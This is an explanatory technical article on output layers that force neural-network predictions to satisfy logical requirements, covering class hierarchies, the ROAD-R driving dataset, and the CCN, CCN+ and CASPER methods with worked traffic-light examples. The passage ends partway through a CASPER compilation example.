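# Neural network output layers that guarantee logical requirements

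## What does a constraint layer do, and what does it guarantee?

A constraint layer is a fixed computation that follows a neural network and turns whatever the network produces into an output that meets a stated requirement. The requirement might be that a road-scene classifier never labels one traffic light both red and green, or that the highest haemoglobin value in a synthetic patient record is at least as large as the lowest. Ordinary training does not guarantee this, because it teaches a network to do well on average, and such a network can still produce an output known to be impossible. The layer rules out these outputs for every input, however the training went, but an output that meets the requirement can still be incorrect.

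Most work on these layers comes from neuro-symbolic AI, the field that combines neural networks with formal logic. *PiShield* (Stoian, Tatomir and colleagues, 2024) calls its layers Shield Layers, while papers on numerical outputs often call them projection layers.

### Scores, thresholds and permitted outputs

A multi-label classifier can assign several labels to the same input. For an input x, such as the part of a video frame inside a box, the network h computes a score between 0 and 1 for each label. These scores form the raw output, h(x). The classifier predicts each label whose score is above a threshold, usually 0.5, and treats the others as absent.

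A requirement is a formally stated condition that every final output must meet. The outputs that meet it form the permitted set S. With n labels, there are 2ⁿ combinations of predicted and absent labels, and the requirement permits some of them. A list of scores belongs to S when thresholding it gives a permitted combination.

A small example will serve throughout. The labels are TrafficLight, Red and Green, and there are three rules:

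- Red implies TrafficLight.
- Green implies TrafficLight.
- Never both Red and Green.

Suppose the raw scores are TrafficLight 0.4, Red 0.7 and Green 0.6. At a threshold of 0.5 the prediction is Red and Green without TrafficLight, which breaks all three rules at once. Of the eight possible combinations, four are permitted:

- no label at all
- TrafficLight alone
- TrafficLight and Red
- TrafficLight and Green

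TrafficLight alone is on the list because no rule requires a colour. (Stoian and colleagues use a similar example with an extra rule that every traffic light shows a colour, which would remove TrafficLight alone from the list.) Changing the threshold does not help much. At 0.3, all three labels pass and the prediction still breaks the third rule. At 0.65, only Red passes, without TrafficLight. At 0.7 and above, the prediction is permitted only because it is empty.

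In some problems the permitted set depends on the input x, and the notation becomes S(x). In *T-SKM-Net* (2025), for example, x fixes the coefficients of a system of linear equations and inequalities, and S(x) is the set of its solutions. According to the survey *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz, 2022), the first rules that researchers built into networks, starting in the late 1980s, tied outputs to input features, and rules about outputs alone became the main interest later. When the requirement depends on the input, some x may have no permitted output, and then no layer can satisfy the requirement. In *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026) generate artificial requirements for testing and use a solver to discard any that leaves some input without a permitted output.

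### How often trained networks break requirements

The best-known evidence that networks do not learn such rules from data comes from ROAD-R, a driving dataset that Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues introduced in 2022. It consists of 22 road videos of about eight minutes each, with boxes drawn around road users and traffic lights. Each box carries some of 41 labels: ten for the agent (such as pedestrian or bus), nineteen for its action, and twelve for its location. A traffic light's colour counts as an action.

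The researchers added 243 handwritten requirements in propositional logic to an existing set of videos and annotations. Of these, 214 state that two labels exclude each other. Most of the others link an action to the agents capable of it. For example, anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Only two are purely positive. They require every box to have at least one agent, and every agent except a traffic light to have at least one location. Together, the requirements permit 4,985,868 of the 2⁴¹ possible label combinations, or about one in 440,000.

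The rules only partly describe what makes a road scene sensible. The journal version, *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2023), explains that the team kept only rules that every human annotation in the dataset already met. Because the annotators had made mistakes, the team dropped some valid rules, such as the rule that nothing moves both towards and away from the car at once. The paper also notes that in some countries a light can be green and amber together, so even the remaining rules do not all hold in every country.

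The team then trained six video-recognition architectures inside the same object detector and varied the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. The violation rate (the share of predictions that broke at least one rule) was above 90% for every model at every threshold, and it reached 99% at a threshold of 0.9. (*Machine Learning with Requirements* (Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by an overlapping team, gives the lowest rate as 89%.) One of the more accurate architectures broke rules more often than a less accurate one. All six at some point labelled a light both red and green. In one case, a model gave a light a consistent label in one frame and labelled it both red and green in the next.

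A good part of the violations behind the 90% figure were probably missing agents and locations rather than contradictions. An empty set of labels breaks exactly two rules, the two positive ones. The typical prediction in the experiment also broke about two, and the violation rate was highest at the highest threshold, where the fewest labels pass. Both kinds of violation are failures for a system that has to act on the output.

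A newer measurement is less extreme. In *A Mathematical Framework and a Suite of Learning Techniques for Neural-Symbolic Systems* (2024, revised 2026), Dickens, Pryor and colleagues trained a transformer-based detector on 15 of the videos and tested it on three. Its predictions met all the requirements in 27.5% of frames, a violation rate of 72.5%. This rate comes from a single run and counts a whole frame as a violation if even one box breaks a requirement, so it is not directly comparable with the earlier rate. When the team added a reasoning step that enforces the requirements on each prediction, every frame complied.

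The problem also occurs outside driving. In the same study, an image classifier identified 97.6% of handwritten digits correctly, but only 70.2% of its readings of Sudoku boards obeyed the rules of the game. Giunchiglia, Imrie and colleagues trained several standard models on UK Biobank health data to predict a person's risk of diabetes within each period from one to ten years. The risk cannot fall as the period gets longer. Predictions from logistic regression and random forests broke that requirement for around 20% of patients, while those from neural networks and XGBoost, a popular decision-tree method, broke it for over 99%.

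### The guarantee

Let L be a map that takes a raw output and returns a corrected one. L is a constraint layer for the permitted set S if

L(h(x)) ∈ S for every network h and every input x.

When the requirement depends on the input, the layer receives x as well, and the condition reads L(h(x), x) ∈ S(x).

Requiring the guarantee to hold for every network h makes the proof manageable. Any list of n scores between 0 and 1 is the raw output of some network, such as one that ignores its input and always returns that list. The condition is therefore equivalent to L(y) lying in S for every such list y, which depends only on L and S. The layer's designer proves this once from the formula for L, without using h's architecture, weights or training data. The proof still holds if an engineer retrains the network or an attacker feeds it a doctored image.

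*CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) defines a model as compliant if, for every input, the values it selects satisfy the constraints. The basic theorem about the paper's layer assumes only that the network's output is a probability distribution, meaning non-negative numbers that add up to one. The PiShield software also needs little information about the network. It builds a layer from the number of outputs and a file containing the requirements, so a company can add the layer to a model whose internals it cannot see.

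The guarantee covers only S. In the traffic-light example, a layer that ignores the scores and always returns the empty set of labels satisfies the definition but is useless, so designers usually want more from a layer than the guarantee.

### Changing as little as possible

One sensible condition is that the layer leave permitted outputs unchanged, so that L(y) = y whenever y is in S. The layer then doesn't reduce accuracy on inputs where the network's output was already permitted. A stronger condition is that L move every output to the nearest point in S, which mathematicians call a projection. This includes the first condition, because a point already in S is its own nearest point in S.

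Which permitted output is "nearest" depends on how one measures distance. Counting changed labels is the obvious choice for yes-or-no outputs, but in the running example it produces a three-way tie. Starting from Red and Green, three of the four permitted outputs are two changes away, and the fourth, TrafficLight alone, is three away. Another criterion has to break the tie, most naturally the scores.

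Konathala and colleagues measure the squared straight-line distance between lists of probabilities. In their illustration, a network gives yellow a probability of 0.3 and two other colours 0.5 and 0.2, but the requirement says that yellow must have the highest probability. The layer raises yellow to 0.405, lowers the second colour to 0.395 and leaves the third at 0.2. Yellow now leads by 0.01, a margin the method adds to avoid ties, and the probabilities still reflect the network's uncertainty about yellow.

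Minimal change can also be defined without distance. *Deep Learning with Hard Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia, 2022) develops a layer for rules of the form "if these labels, then that one". The layer keeps every label the network predicted and adds the smallest set that satisfies the rules. This suits class hierarchies well, but the layer can't correct a prediction that contains both Red and Green, because that requires removing a label. The smallest change is also not always the best one, since changing the fewest labels on ROAD-R slightly lowered the accuracy of all six models.

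### Four other ways to deal with violations

The most common alternative is a soft penalty, an extra term in the training loss that grows as the outputs stray from the rules. Computing it requires a numerical degree of satisfaction for each rule. *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2024) describes one method, which rewrites each rule as a list of alternatives and takes the highest score among them, using one minus the score for a negated label. "Never both Red and Green" becomes "not Red, or not Green", with a degree of max(1 − 0.7, 1 − 0.6) = 0.4. The other two rules also have a degree of 0.4, so the penalty, one minus the average degree, is 0.6. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this penalty.

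But the penalty competes with the rest of the loss, and it applies only during training, so nothing in the finished network computes the rules. Giunchiglia and colleagues tried penalties of this kind on ROAD-R with weights of 1, 10 and 100 and saw no significant drop in the number of predictions that broke a rule. *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection for control problems, where a penalty during training does not ensure that outputs in use obey the constraints. Penalties can still improve accuracy, particularly when labelled data are scarce, and a designer can use one together with a layer.

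Rejecting bad outputs is simpler. A program checks each output and discards those that fail, which is safe as long as the surrounding system can do without an answer, as it sometimes can in object detection. *MOD-CL* (Moriyama, Inoue and colleagues, 2024) keeps only boxes in which some agent label scores above the threshold, which satisfies the rule that every box has an agent. As a general policy on ROAD-R, however, rejection would have discarded more than nine predictions in ten. Buleshnyi and colleagues offer rejection as one way to build consistent datasets, where it makes more sense because their generator can draw a new input and try again, which a car cannot do.

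A third option is to call a solver at run time. A solver is a general-purpose search program, used here to look for the permitted output closest to the raw one. For ROAD-R, Giunchiglia and colleagues gave the solver the 243 rules as requirements and the network's 41 decisions as preferences, each with a penalty for overriding it. This guaranteed that the outputs complied, and the search took about a millisecond at most. A solver that always finishes meets the definition of a constraint layer above, but it differs in practice. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and the search starts afresh for each prediction. A typical solver also passes no gradients back to the network, so the network cannot learn with the correction in place. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *CAffNet* that correcting outputs only after training may give worse results for this reason,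 and they train their layer jointly with the network.

Despite that argument, a solver is a serious alternative to a layer where it is fast enough. In synthetic tests by Buleshnyi and colleagues, exact repair by a solver did better than differentiable correction layers that rely on heuristics.

Verification checks whether a trained network satisfies a property for every input, without changing its outputs, and returns either a proof or a counterexample. According to Giunchiglia's thesis, verification methods scale poorly to large networks, while testing, the less computationally demanding substitute, can find violations but cannot show that there are none. A proof also applies only to one set of weights, so a retrained network needs a new one. Verification would have returned a counterexample for each of the six ROAD-R models, but would not have repaired them. It can, however, address relational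 requirements, such as robustness to small changes in the input. These requirements compare outputs on several inputs, so a layer that processes one output at a time has no direct way to check them.

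## How does a layer keep predictions consistent with a class hierarchy?

The simplest requirements in wide use come from class hierarchies, in which anything that belongs to a class also belongs to every broader class above it. Biologists use the Gene Ontology, a catalogue of terms that runs from the general to the specific, to describe what proteins do. A protein with the function "purine nucleotide binding" must also have the function "nucleotide binding". Biologists call this the true path rule, and according to *Gene Ontology consistent protein function prediction*, computational methods often neglect it. Medical image labels form hierarchies too, so an X-ray labelled "stomach" must also be labelled "gastrointestinal system".

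Predicting such labels is called hierarchical multi-label classification. One protein can have functions on several branches, and a term in the Gene Ontology can have more than one parent. Specific classes are hard to learn because they have fewer examples than the classes above them.

Classifiers that score each class separately often contradict the hierarchy. In *Consistent probabilistic outputs for protein function prediction*, Obozinski, Lanckriet and colleagues (2008) scored 2,000 proteins on 2,931 Gene Ontology terms. In 10.96% of the 8.83 million parent-child pairs, the specific term had a higher probability than the general one. In 4,645 pairs, more than two per protein, the gap was larger than 0.5.

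### Two kinds of violation

A logical violation occurs when a model predicts a subclass but not its superclass at the chosen threshold. A hierarchy violation occurs when the model gives the subclass a higher score than the superclass, regardless of the threshold.

In the traffic-light example, Red scored 0.7 and TrafficLight 0.4, which is a hierarchy violation. It becomes a logical violation at any threshold from 0.4 up to, but not including, 0.7. The model predicts both labels at lower thresholds and neither at higher ones.

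A model without hierarchy violations therefore has no logical violations at any threshold. Every hierarchy violation produces a logical violation at some threshold, such as the superclass's score. Ruling out hierarchy violations is the safer aim because the user can then change the threshold without introducing logical violations.

### The maximum layer

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, introduced a layer that does this with a single operation. Their system, C-HMCNN, consists of an ordinary network h, the layer, and a modified training loss. For a class A, let D(A) be the set containing A and all its subclasses at every level below. The layer's output for A is the highest raw score in that set:

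output(A) = max of h(B) over all B in D(A)

The proof that no hierarchy violation can occur takes two lines:

1. If A is a subclass of C, every class in D(A) is also in D(C).
2. The maximum over the larger set is at least as high as the maximum over the smaller one, so output(A) ≤ output(C).

The layer doesn't change scores that already respect the hierarchy, because each class then has the highest score in its own set. In the traffic-light example, the layer raises TrafficLight from 0.4 to 0.7 and leaves Red and Green alone. At a threshold of 0.5, the prediction now contains all three labels. It obeys both subclass rules but breaks "never both Red and Green", which is not a subclass rule.

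### Raising the superclass or lowering the subclass

The opposite correction gives the same guarantee. It lowers each class's score to the minimum among the class and all its superclasses. Red and Green would both drop to 0.4, and at a threshold of 0.5 the layer would predict no classes.

The better correction depends on which score was wrong. Obozinski and colleagues show both cases in the predictions for one protein, casein kinase 1. The classifiers made confident, correct predictions for four intermediate terms but missed two broader terms above them, so the broader scores should rise. They also wrongly predicted "protein homodimerization activity" although both of its parent terms had confident, correct negative predictions, so the score for the more specific term should fall.

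A compromise is to adjust both scores. Isotonic regression projects the raw scores onto the nearest consistent ones, measured by total squared distance. A subclass at 0.3 and a superclass at 0.1 would both become 0.2. Obozinski and colleagues compared 11 corrections. Many reduced precision (the share of predicted labels that are correct), but isotonic regression usually improved on the uncorrected scores and almost never did worse. However, it requires solving an optimisation problem for each protein, while taking the maximum requires only comparisons. *Hierarchical Ensemble Methods for Protein Function Prediction* mentions approximate algorithms for hierarchies with too many links.

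Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz used points in a square to show that the shape of the classes matters as well. The subclass A is a small rectangle, and the superclass B consists of that rectangle and a larger one. The researchers trained two networks with four hidden neurons each:

- The first learned A and B directly. Where A scored higher than B, a correction lowered A to B's score.
- The second learned A and "B without A". The score for B was the maximum of the two.

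The first network did better when the small rectangle lay inside the large one, because B was then a single rectangle, while "B without A" was a rectangle with a hole. The second network did better when the rectangles were apart, because each of its outputs had only one rectangle to learn. The researchers moved the small rectangle from outside to inside in nine steps, with ten runs at each. The first network did poorly in the first three steps and well from the sixth, while the second did well in the first five and then declined.

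The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of raising scores versus lowering them, because the two networks also learned different targets. The paper notes that much the same would hold if the first network's correction raised B instead. The experiment does show that a superclass is sometimes easier to learn whole and sometimes easier to assemble from its parts. C-HMCNN did well at all nine steps. It used A's score for B at none of the points in A when the small rectangle was inside the other, at 85% of them at the halfway step, and at all of them when the rectangles were apart.

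### Why ordinary training goes wrong

This flexibility depends on the loss function. Networks of this kind usually train on cross-entropy. For a class with score p, this loss is −ln(p) if the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) if the label is 0. Applying it after the maximum layer can push scores in the wrong direction.

The paper gives an example with one subclass A and its superclass B. The correct labels are 0 for A and 1 for B, and the raw scores are 0.3 for A and 0.1 for B. The network should learn to lower A and raise B. But the layer replaces B's score with the maximum, 0.3, which is A's score. Cross-entropy is then

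−ln(1 − h(A)) − ln(h(A)),

and B's own score has dropped out of the formula. The gradient for A is 1/0.7 − 1/0.3, or about −1.9, and the gradient for B is 0. Training moves each score against its gradient, so it raises A, which is wrong, and leaves B where it is.

The modified loss changes one thing. For a class whose label is 1, it takes the maximum only over those members of D that also have label 1. A has label 0, so it no longer counts towards B, and the loss becomes

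−ln(1 − h(A)) − ln(h(B)).

The gradients are now 1/0.7, or about 1.4, for A and −1/0.1 = −10 for B. Training lowers A and raises B.

The problem gets worse in deep hierarchies. Suppose a class with label 0 has n superclasses with label 1 and outscores them all. Then n terms of the cross-entropy loss push its score up and one pushes it down, so training lowers the score only if it is above n/(n + 1), or about 0.91 with ten superclasses.

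*Multi-Label Classification Neural Networks with Hard Logical Constraints* (Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, 2021) proves that the modified loss avoids this. For every example and every class, the gradient of the loss with respect to the raw score is at least zero if the label is 0, and at most zero if the label is 1. The proof assumes that the training labels obey the hierarchy. If a class has label 1, all its superclasses do too, so its score can enter only loss terms that decrease as the score rises. The loss excludes the scores of classes with label 0 from those terms, so they can enter only terms that increase with the score.

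The theorem guarantees that the loss never pushes a score in the wrong direction, but some gradients are zero. For example, if a correct subclass already scores above its correct superclass, the superclass's own score gets no push. The guarantee also applies only to the gradients with respect to the scores. Because all classes share the network's weights, a training step can still move a particular score in the wrong direction.

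A reviewer for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks* (2020), asked whether the maximum might trap training in poor solutions. An experiment with nine overlapping rectangles, one for each class, suggests that this is mainly a danger with cross-entropy. Over ten runs, the layer with cross-entropy averaged 0.938 on the accuracy measure described below, and its worst run scored 0.871. With the modified loss, the average was 0.974 and the worst run scored 0.964. The best run with each loss scored 0.990.

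### Results on 20 benchmarks

The main evaluation used 20 datasets with between 46 and 4,166 classes. Sixteen concern gene functions and combine each of eight sets of measurements with two hierarchies, the Gene Ontology and the smaller FunCat. The other four are two sets of medical images, one of microalgae images and one of emails from the company Enron. Most are small, with between 692 and 7,000 training examples.

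The measure is the area under a curve that plots precision against recall, the share of correct labels that the model finds, as the threshold varies. The curve is based on the pooled decisions for all classes. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing on FunCat would score about 0.02. C-HMCNN scored between 0.195 and 0.306 on FunCat.

Two of the four competitors were Clus-Ens, an ensemble of decision trees, and HMC-LMLP, which trains a separate network for each level of the hierarchy. The other two, HMCN-F and HMCN-R, are larger networks that combine predictions for each level with predictions for the whole hierarchy. The researchers ran Clus-Ens and HMC-LMLP themselves and copied the published figures for HMCN-F and HMCN-R, whose code was not public.

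C-HMCNN had the best score on 17 of the 20 datasets and an average rank of 1.25. HMCN-F came second with 1.90, followed by HMCN-R (2.93), Clus-Ens (3.93) and HMC-LMLP (5.00). The lead over HMCN-F was statistically significant (p = 0.006) but mostly small, ranging from 0.001 to 0.008 on the eight FunCat datasets. It was large on the microalgae dataset (0.758 against 0.530), but C-HMCNN scored lower on one Gene Ontology dataset (0.414 against 0.465).

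Some NeurIPS reviewers doubted how much these benchmarks could show. One pointed out that they were old, small and built on hand-made features, so they made no use of a neural network's main strength, learning its own features. Even after the rebuttal, this reviewer did not see why a neural network should beat decision trees on such data. The objection is about accuracy and does not dispute the guarantee that predictions respect the hierarchy.

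Another reviewer argued that the maximum was not new, because a protein-function system called DeepGO already used it in training, and that the new loss added little. The researchers ran two ablations relevant to this criticism, in which they removed parts of the system. The table averages their scores over the eight FunCat datasets.

| Version | 2020 paper | 2021 article |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, then lower the subclass | 0.225 | – |
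| Cross-entropy, then raise the superclass | – | 0.244 |
| Cross-entropy, trained with the maximum layer in place | 0.237 | 0.242 |
| Modified loss and maximum layer (C-HMCNN) | 0.241 | 0.264 |

The columns are not directly comparable. The 2020 figures come from validation data, while the 2021 figures for the full system are identical to its test results. Within each column, the full system was best on all eight datasets. The 2020 figures support the reviewer, as the loss added only 0.004 on average. In the revised version by Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, it added 0.022 and accounted for the entire gain. Having the layer in place during training was no better than applying the maximum afterwards, as long as the loss was cross-entropy. (The average ranks printed under the revised table are still the 2020 ones and do not fit the new figures.)

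In 2020 the maximum layer beat lowering on seven datasets and tied on the eighth. Training with the layer brought no benefit of its own in 2021, so the maximum layer probably did better because raising the superclass suits these gene data better than lowering.

### Hierarchical classification in 2025 and 2026

In *GHiML*, Xu, Ayyagari and colleagues (2026) call C-HMCNN the predominant framework for hierarchical classification with constraints and apply it to seafloor photographs, with a hierarchy of up to 293 classes. Every version of their model has the same C-HMCNN output stage, so their experiments don't test it against alternatives. Layers that assign probability only to permitted label sets have scored higher than C-HMCNN on exact match.

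The maximum layer rules out logical violations when all classes share one threshold. In the seafloor study, however, Xu and colleagues choose a separate threshold for each class because rare classes seldom reach 0.5. A superclass with a score of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.7 would then be predicted absent, while its subclass, with a score of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.4, would be predicted present. To prevent this, they require each class's threshold to be no higher than that of any of its subclasses.

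Rare classes are the larger practical problem. *Improving Detection of Rare Nodes in Hierarchical Multi-Label Learning*, by Xu, Gillis and colleagues (2026), a team that overlaps with the seafloor group, re-examined C-HMCNN on the FunCat datasets at a threshold of 0.5. Recall averaged equally over classes was 0.3% to 4.3%. The pooled measure was higher, at 20% to 31%, because common classes and easy negatives dominate it. Most classes never appeared in a prediction. Enforcing the hierarchy doesn't prevent this, because an empty prediction obeys every subclass rule. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss raised recall about fivefold on some datasets, but recall stayed below 9% on all eight.

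A simpler method works if each item belongs to exactly one most specific class. For iNaturalist, a collection of species photographs, Xu and colleagues dropped the modified loss. Their network assigns 10,000 species probabilities that sum to one, and each broader group receives the sum of its species' probabilities. Because probabilities are never negative, a group is always at least as probable as any species or subgroup within it, as the hierarchy requires.

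Many recent methods encourage consistency without guaranteeing it. *Clinically-Inspired Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification of Chest X-rays with a Penalty-Based Loss Function* (2025) uses a soft penalty. *Path-Level Structural and Semantic Alignment for Hierarchical Multi-Label Text Classification* (2026) builds the hierarchy into the network's internal representation of texts and labels. *A neurosymbolic Approach with Epistemic Deep Learning for Hierarchical Image Classification* (2026) replaces the predicted broad class only when the classifier for specific classes has high confidence and the broad classifier gives the matching parent a low probability. When the specific classifier has low confidence, the broad prediction stays, so the two predictions can still disagree.

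Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, have the same difficulty. *The LLM Bottleneck* (2025) tested such models on six taxonomies and found every model unsatisfactory. According to *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026), these models often name the species correctly but get the broader classes wrong. For a single item in a known taxonomy, a program can avoid this error by looking up the broader classes once it has the species.

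## How are general logical rules between labels enforced?

Subclass rules are easy to enforce because raising the broader class's score always fixes a violation. The rule "never both Red and Green" instead requires lowering one of the two labels' scores, and either would work. Other rules depend on which labels are absent. For example, an abdominal image that shows neither the middle nor the upper abdomen must show the lower abdomen.

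Research teams with some members in common have extended the guarantee to general logical rules in stages. CCN accepts rules with negated conditions, CCN+ accepts any rule in propositional logic, and CASPER handles variables with more than two values.

### Rules with negated conditions

Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz introduced CCN, short for coherent-by-construction network, in their 2021 article. Its rules have the form

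A₁, …, Aₖ, not Aₖ₊₁, …, not Aₙ → A.

If the first k labels are present and the others on the left are absent, then A must be present too. A subclass rule has a single positive condition. The abdomen rule has one positive and two negated conditions:

abdomen, not middleAbdomen, not upperAbdomen → lowerAbdomen.

The layer ensures that the label a rule implies scores at least as high as the lowest value among the rule's conditions. A positive condition's value is its label's score, and a negated condition's value is one minus that score. For example, suppose a rule says that abdomen without middleAbdomen or upperAbdomen implies lowerAbdomen. If abdomen scores 0.9, middleAbdomen 0.2 and upperAbdomen 0.3, the conditions have values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so the layer raises lowerAbdomen to 0.7 if its score is lower. For a rule whose only condition is positive, this is the same operation as the maximum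 layer for hierarchies.

The order in which the layer applies the rules matters when they have negated conditions. Suppose a second rule states that an image of the stomach shows the upper abdomen, and the network predicts only abdomen and stomach. If the layer applies the abdomen rule first, it finds no upperAbdomen label and adds lowerAbdomen. The stomach rule then adds upperAbdomen, which removes the reason for adding lowerAbdomen. If the layer applies the stomach rule first, it adds upperAbdomen, and the abdomen rule no longer applies.

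CCN avoids the problem by accepting only stratified rules, in which no label depends on its own negation, either directly or through other rules. The labels can then be sorted into levels, called strata, so that every negated condition refers to a lower level than the rule's conclusion. The layer processes the levels from lowest to highest, so each label has its final value before any rule uses its negation.

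The correction is also unique because, within a level, the negated conditions are already settled and only the positive conditions can still change. Adding a label can make more of the level's rules apply but never fewer, so the layer reaches the same smallest set of labels whatever order it applies them in. Because it never withdraws a label, it never has to revisit a rule it has applied, and the work grows only linearly with the number of rules.

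More than one set of labels can be the smallest that satisfies the rules. For example, if the network predicts only abdomen, adding either middleAbdomen or lowerAbdomen would satisfy the abdomen rule. CCN adds lowerAbdomen because it is the rule's conclusion. Every label CCN adds must follow from the network's predictions through some chain of rules.

If the rules are not stratified, there may be several such corrections or none. For example, suppose the rules are "if not A, then B" and "if not B, then A", and the network predicts neither label. Adding either label alone is a valid correction. The single rule "if not A, then A" has no such correction, because it justifies adding A only when A is absent. According to Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz, finding a correction for rules that are not stratified, or establishing that none exists, can take exponential time.

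Like C-HMCNN, CCN combines the layer with a modified loss that teaches the network when to rely on the rules. In tests on 16 common multi-label datasets with added rules, it outperformed standard approaches that corrected the outputs of four existing multi-label systems in a separate step.

CCN accepts only rules whose conclusion is that some label is present. Predicting every label satisfies any set of such rules, so they cannot express a requirement like "never both Red and Green".

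### Any rule in propositional logic

Giunchiglia, Tatomir and colleagues (2024), in *CCN+*, removed this restriction. Their layer accepts any requirement in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". A user of the PiShield software writes the requirement as a list of clauses, one per line. A clause is a set of alternatives, at least one of which must hold. The traffic-light rules become:

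- not Red, or TrafficLight
- not Green, or TrafficLight
- not Red, or not Green

Omitting a single clause can change which predictions a layer corrects. The sample file that Stoian and colleagues give for traffic lights requires every light to have a colour and forbids two colours on the same light, but it has no clause stating that a colour implies a traffic light. The prediction "Red and Green without TrafficLight" therefore meets every requirement in the file, and a layer built from it would not change that prediction.

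A clause doesn't specify which label should change. "Not Red, or not Green" can mean "if Red, then not Green" or "if Green, then not Red". CCN+ chooses between these readings using a variable ordering, the sequence in which the layer fixes the labels. According to Buleshnyi and colleagues, CCN+ compiles the clauses into rules along the ordering and then corrects the labels in that order. Each clause becomes a rule about whichever of its labels comes last, so the layer changes only that label to satisfy the clause.

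Compilation also has to uncover conflicts that the original clauses leave implicit. Suppose Red implies TrafficLight, and nothing is both a TrafficLight and a Pedestrian. If the layer fixes Red first, Pedestrian second and TrafficLight last, it could accept both Red and Pedestrian, since no clause contains both. TrafficLight would then have no permitted value, because Red requires it and Pedestrian forbids it. Combining the two clauses, a step called resolution, gives the missing clause, "not Red, or not Pedestrian". The layer then removes Pedestrian as soon as it has accepted Red.

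Once the rules are ready, each label has a permitted interval of scores. Rules that conclude the label is present set a lower limit, and rules that conclude it is absent set an upper one. The layer moves any score outside the interval to the nearest limit and leaves other scores unchanged.

### The traffic light in three orderings

The raw scores in the running example are TrafficLight 0.4, Red 0.7 and Green 0.6, with a threshold of 0.5.

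With Red first, the layer keeps Red at 0.7. The rule "if Red, then not Green" limits Green to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, and "if Red, then TrafficLight" raises TrafficLight to 0.7. With Green first, Green stays at 0.6, Red falls to 0.4 and TrafficLight rises to 0.6. With TrafficLight first, TrafficLight stays at 0.4, which counts as absent. The subclass rules then apply in reverse, as "if no TrafficLight, then not Red" and "if no TrafficLight, then not Green", and limit both colours to 0.4.

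| First label | TrafficLight | Red | Green | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | TrafficLight and Red |
| Green | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | TrafficLight and Green |
| TrafficLight | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | no label |

The order of the other two labels makes no difference here, so the six orderings produce only these three results. None produces the fourth permitted combination, TrafficLight alone.

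All three results satisfy the guarantee, which ensures that the output belongs to the permitted set. The ordering influences which member of that set the layer returns, and for a car approaching a junction, "red light", "green light" and "nothing there" are very different outputs.

Each of the three results changes two labels. If the scores are independent probabilities, the result TrafficLight and Red has a probability of 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.112, while each of the other two has a probability of 0.072. Only the orderings that begin with Red produce the most probable permitted combination.

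A poor ordering can also make the layer change far more predictions than necessary. For example, if a superclass has a score of 0.49 and ten subclasses each have a score of 0.9, putting the superclass first makes the layer remove all ten subclasses, although adding the superclass would have satisfied every rule. It therefore makes sense to put the labels that the network predicts most reliably early in the ordering.

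### Accuracy with CCN+

ROAD-R, the driving dataset with 243 requirements, is the hardest published test of CCN+ on real images. Stoian and colleagues report a frame-wise mean average precision of 0.303 with the layer in place during training, compared with 0.288 for the unconstrained baseline, a relative gain of about 5%. This metric measures how well the model finds and labels objects in individual frames, and a perfect model would score 1. By contrast, the solver that changed the fewest labels had slightly lowered accuracy on the same dataset. The CCN+ figures are aggregates with no measure of spread, so they don't show how much the gain varied.

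Giunchiglia and colleagues evaluated CCN+ on 19 datasets, including ROAD-R, and report that it outperformed both the corresponding networks without the layer and the best existing models. As in the earlier systems, they adapted the loss to the layer, so these results reflect the combined effect of the layer and the loss.

Buleshnyi and colleagues obtained weaker results on artificial tasks with randomly generated clauses. They compared CCN+ with a solver that finds the permitted output with the fewest changed labels. With two clauses per label, where the uncorrected network did worst, CCN+ improved accuracy by 1.0% and the solver by 3.9%. With four clauses per label, CCN+ lowered accuracy by 1.6%, while the solver raised it by 1.6%. The standard errors for CCN+ were 0.8 and 1.3, so its effect is uncertain in both cases, but the solver clearly did better. Both methods guarantee compliance,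 so the difference comes from which permitted output they reach and how they affect training. The researchers suspect that CCN+ does worse because it corrects one label at a time.

### Variables with many values

Many outputs are choices among several values, such as the digit in an image or the next square on a map. CCN+ can represent a digit with ten yes-or-no labels, but it then needs extra clauses to ensure that exactly one is true. The number of labels and clauses grows quickly in large problems.

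CASPER, the layer by Konathala and colleagues, works with such variables directly. The network gives a probability to each value of each variable and predicts the most probable value. The user writes the requirement as signed clauses, which are lists of alternatives, each stating that a variable takes one of a given set of values.

In the paper's example, an image shows a shape that is yellow, red or blue, is a circle, square or triangle, and is small or big. The requirement is that every big or yellow shape is a circle. This takes two signed clauses:

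- Shape is in {circle}, or Size is in {small}.
- Shape is in {circle}, or Colour is in {red, blue}.

Any propositional formula has an equivalent in this signed notation, and vice versa, but the signed version is more compact for variables with many values.

#### Compiling from the last variable to the first

CASPER uses a variable ordering that the user specifies. Before the layer processes any inputs, it works through the ordering backwards and asks of each variable which earlier choices would leave it without a permitted value. The tool for this is signed resolution. In the formula below, Y is a variable, S and S′ are sets of values, and φ and φ′ stand for the remaining alternatives in two clauses. From

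(Y in S, or φ) and (Y in S′, or φ′),

it follows that

(Y in both S and S′, or φ, or φ′).

If S and S′ have no value in common, the first alternative is impossible and the clause reduces to "φ or φ′". This new clause contains only earlier variables, so the layer can detect a conflict before it reaches Y.

The paper's two clauses never conflict, because a circle satisfies both. A small change creates a conflict. Suppose yellow shapes must be circles but big shapes must be squares, and the ordering is Colour, Size, Shape. The clauses are now:

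- Shape is in {circle}, or Colour is in {red, blue}.
- Shape is in {square}, or Size is in {small}.

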